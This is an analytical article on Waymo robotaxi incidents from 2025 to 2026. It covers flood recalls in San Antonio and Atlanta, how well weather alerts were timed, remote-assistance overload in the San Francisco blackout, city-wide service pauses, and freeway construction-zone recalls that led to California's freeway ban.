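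An unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt.

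Data delay played no part in this, because the car had detected the water itself and the report describes the defect as slowing without stopping, not late detection. At the wet-road braking rate used earlier, a car that reacts in half a second needs about 50 meters to stop from 40 mph. The report doesn't say how far away the water was when the car detected it.

The report also leaves the cause field blank. A sudden stop on a fast road can lead to a rear-end crash, so the designers may have had a reason to prefer slowing down to stopping. But when the taxi is empty, a detour costs very little compared with losing the car, so under the cost threshold even a small chance of impassable water justifies stopping.

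Waymo restricted its cars the same day, and four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. No car had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owns them all and had already applied the interim remedy. The remedy used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

The interim remedy changed where the cars could go while Waymo worked on a final one. A car that still reached floodwater on a fast road might drive in, as the San Antonio car had. Waymo now had to learn of the flood risk before a car got there, so if a weather alert came late, the car could end up in the water.

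### Atlanta, May 20, 2026

A month later, a sudden storm flooded Atlanta during the evening rush hour, and an unoccupied Waymo got stuck on North Avenue. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that, according to Waymo, the car was stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of the company's internal triggers could take effect.

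Readers can check the alert times against the National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) and the agency's later update, *Flash Flood Statement* (2026). The timeline below adds local news reports, including FOX 5 Atlanta's *LIVE BLOG*, and a rain measurement from AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026).

| Time | Event | Source |
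|---|---|---|
| 3:50 p.m. | Start of two hours in which one weather station measures 4.27 inches of rain | AccuWeather |
| 4:49 p.m. | A strong, nearly stationary thunderstorm is over the city | FOX 5 Atlanta |
| 5:16 p.m. | Forecasters issue a flash flood warning after 1 to 1.5 inches of rain | National Weather Service |
| Just before 5:30 p.m. | Flooding closes the interstate downtown | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
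| 5:48 p.m. | Forecasters cite media reports of flooding on the interstate | National Weather Service |
| About 6 p.m. | The unoccupied Waymo is stuck on North Avenue | WSB-TV |
| 6:23 p.m. | Some of the water has receded | FOX 5 Atlanta |

The official record partly supports Waymo. The Weather Service labeled the 5:16 p.m. warning as new and described flash flooding as "ongoing or expected to begin shortly," so the warning gave little or no lead time.

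The time the car got stuck is less certain. WSB-TV puts it at around 6 p.m., 44 minutes after the warning. If that is right, Waymo had an official warning and still had a car on the road. But 6 p.m. may be when witnesses noticed the car, not when it entered the water. The car's log would show the actual time.

Waymo's explanation fits another car's case even less well. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck in floodwater three times on one ride, with about 15 minutes between the first and second stops. A photo caption in the newspaper says the car picked her up on Wednesday evening. If that means 5 p.m. or later, the second and third stops almost certainly came after the warning.

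Acting on the warning at once might not have been enough either. The interstate closed less than 14 minutes after forecasters issued the warning, and Knudsen's trip normally takes 20 minutes. Even if Waymo had refused all new rides from 5:16, a car that started the same trip at 5:15 would still have been on the road when the interstate closed.

A restriction triggered by a warning therefore works only if the warning comes early enough before the flood for Waymo to receive it, make a decision and get its cars off low-lying streets. In Atlanta, Waymo could not have made up for the late warning by acting faster.

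Confirmation of the flood also took time to reach the official feed. Forecasters had based the warning on radar, and their 5:48 p.m. update cited broadcasters' reports of flooding on the interstate, which had closed about 20 minutes earlier.

At 4:49 p.m., 27 minutes before the warning, a strong storm was already almost stationary over the city and could have triggered an earlier pause. Pausing service for every such storm would have cleared more cars in time, but it would also have stopped the taxis on many days without a flood.

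No weather alert would warn a car about flooding from a broken water main, so everything would depend on the car's own response. The Atlanta newspaper asked Waymo what that response would be, and the company did not answer.

That response was poor on Knudsen's ride. By her account, her Waymo entered the water at normal speed at the second stop. At the third, under a bridge, it took the right lane, where the water was deeper, while other drivers were getting through more easily in the left lane. Their movement was fresh evidence of the water's depth, which would have helped a car that couldn't measure depth directly.

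Waymo said the car on North Avenue "encountered a flooded road and stopped." The water then rose almost to the top of its wheel wells. A car can stop safely at the edge of a flood, but once it is in rising water it has to get out.

Human drivers made the same mistake that evening. Traffic cameras showed cars driving into the water on the interstate, where firefighters found four vehicles in trouble. Beside the Waymo on North Avenue, a woman had to climb out of her car's window. Waymo said only one of its cars needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed for a time. Nobody can say whether the robotaxis did worse than human drivers without knowing how many of each came to a flooded street.

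A fleet has an advantage over separate drivers because the first car to detect a flooded street can, in principle, close it to all the others within seconds. This wouldn't save the first car, but it would give the others a more recent warning than any official alert.

### Pausing whole cities

Waymo paused its Atlanta service that evening. Its San Antonio service had been suspended since late April, according to Claims Journal. Within a week, Waymo had also paused service in Nashville, Houston, Dallas and Austin, although service in some of the six cities had resumed by May 27. Waymo said it had paused service in Texas "out of an abundance of caution for the forecasted severe ..." according to the Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026).

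Pausing service based on a forecast avoids relying on a warning that may come late, because the cars are off the road before the rain starts. However, it also interrupts service for longer. Atlanta's flash flood warning lasted six hours, but riders there waited a week for service to return, and riders in San Antonio waited about a month. Forecasters expected more storms in Atlanta over the holiday weekend, so at least some of the extra caution there was reasonable.

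Waymo gave riders no date for the return of service and told them to check the app. The benefit of the pauses is hard to measure, because a parked car provides no evidence of whether its route would have flooded.

A warning can arrive in time for a robotaxi company to pause service. Waymo did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning issued early that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The company later resumed service.

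The lasting solution is a car that responds correctly to the water in front of it. In its letter of May 11, 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA listed the final remedy for the San Antonio defect as under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. After the Atlanta flood nine days later, Waymo said it was still working on software updates.

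### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed replies and added to congestion.

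Videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Torres (2025).

Checking with a person is a reasonable default for a single car at a broken signal. Waymo said the practice dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It failed in the blackout because the outage made many cars request help at the same time.

Suppose, for example, that remote staff can answer 200 requests an hour. An outage that produces 150 requests an hour causes only short waits, but one that produces 240 makes the queue grow by 40 cars an hour. After three hours, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 36 minutes for an answer that takes less than a minute on a normal day.

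The true situation would be worse, because cars waiting for help can lead to more requests. A car waiting at an intersection blocks others, which may then need help getting around it. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

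The 7,000 crossings don't show how well the default worked. To judge that, investigators would need to know how many requests the cars made, how long the longest waits were and how many lanes the waiting cars blocked. Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of disabled lights, and the city's emergency managers had advised residents to stay home. But city leaders said that Waymo should "do better," KTVU reported.

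As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park. It then brought them back to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive (2025) also reported. Sending the whole fleet back at once would have put more cars on the crowded streets.

Even one stopped car can delay emergency responders. In March 2026, a Waymo briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). A police officer had to talk to the company through the car's speaker system, and at least a minute passed before the car drove away.

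Other companies' fleets have stopped together too. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) compares the blackout with an incident in China in which at least a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic.

Waymo's solution was to give its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively." This should reduce the number of requests, but cars that request fewer checks will sometimes proceed where a person would have told them to wait. The cars also depend on another outside feed. If news of an outage arrives 20 minutes late, they may keep filling the queue until then.

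### San Francisco floods, November 2026

On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that at about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the only passable lanes. A witness said it was the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

Unlike the San Antonio car, this one stopped. That doesn't prove Waymo has fixed the defect behind the recall, because the recall concerned faster roads. Stopping protected the car but left other drivers to go through deeper water or sit in traffic. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several robotaxis caused traffic jams this way during the storm.

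Across town, Edward Frazer had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo on the way from North Beach to Mission Bay. He said the car had pulled over more than ten times and that he could no longer reach support. He thought too many people were probably calling. He may be wrong about the cause, but a flood, like a blackout, can overload remote staff when many people call at once.

Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after the Oak Street car stopped, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service. The reduction meant fewer cars could get stuck or need help, but each remaining car was just as likely to meet a flooded street.

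Five days later, Waymo acted sooner. It paused Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, citing public safety advisories, exceptionally high tides and forecasts of a severe storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The tides were due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday.

*SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had announced the pause the night before. He also advised residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel. Anyone who had planned to do so by robotaxi had to find another ride. Starting the pause later would have kept the service available for most of Monday, but Waymo would have had to rely on the forecast of when the flooding would begin.

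### Closed freeways

Road crews can close a lane after Waymo's last map update, so a car also has to respond to the signs, cones and police officers in front of it. In June 2026, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) announced a recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles that might enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. Some cars had driven past signs marking closed ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

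As an interim remedy, Waymo again limited where the cars could go, this time by restricting freeway driving. It was to update the software later so they could detect and avoid construction zones.

The problem returned on November 5, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

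Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the ban covered only California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The halt was the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo issued new recalls later in November, after its robotaxis had driven into closed freeway lanes (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488 and reported that cars had also failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

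A faster feed of road closures could help with construction zones if crews entered each closure as they set it up. It would help much less when police stop traffic on the spot for only a few minutes, because an officer's raised hand may be the only notice the car gets.
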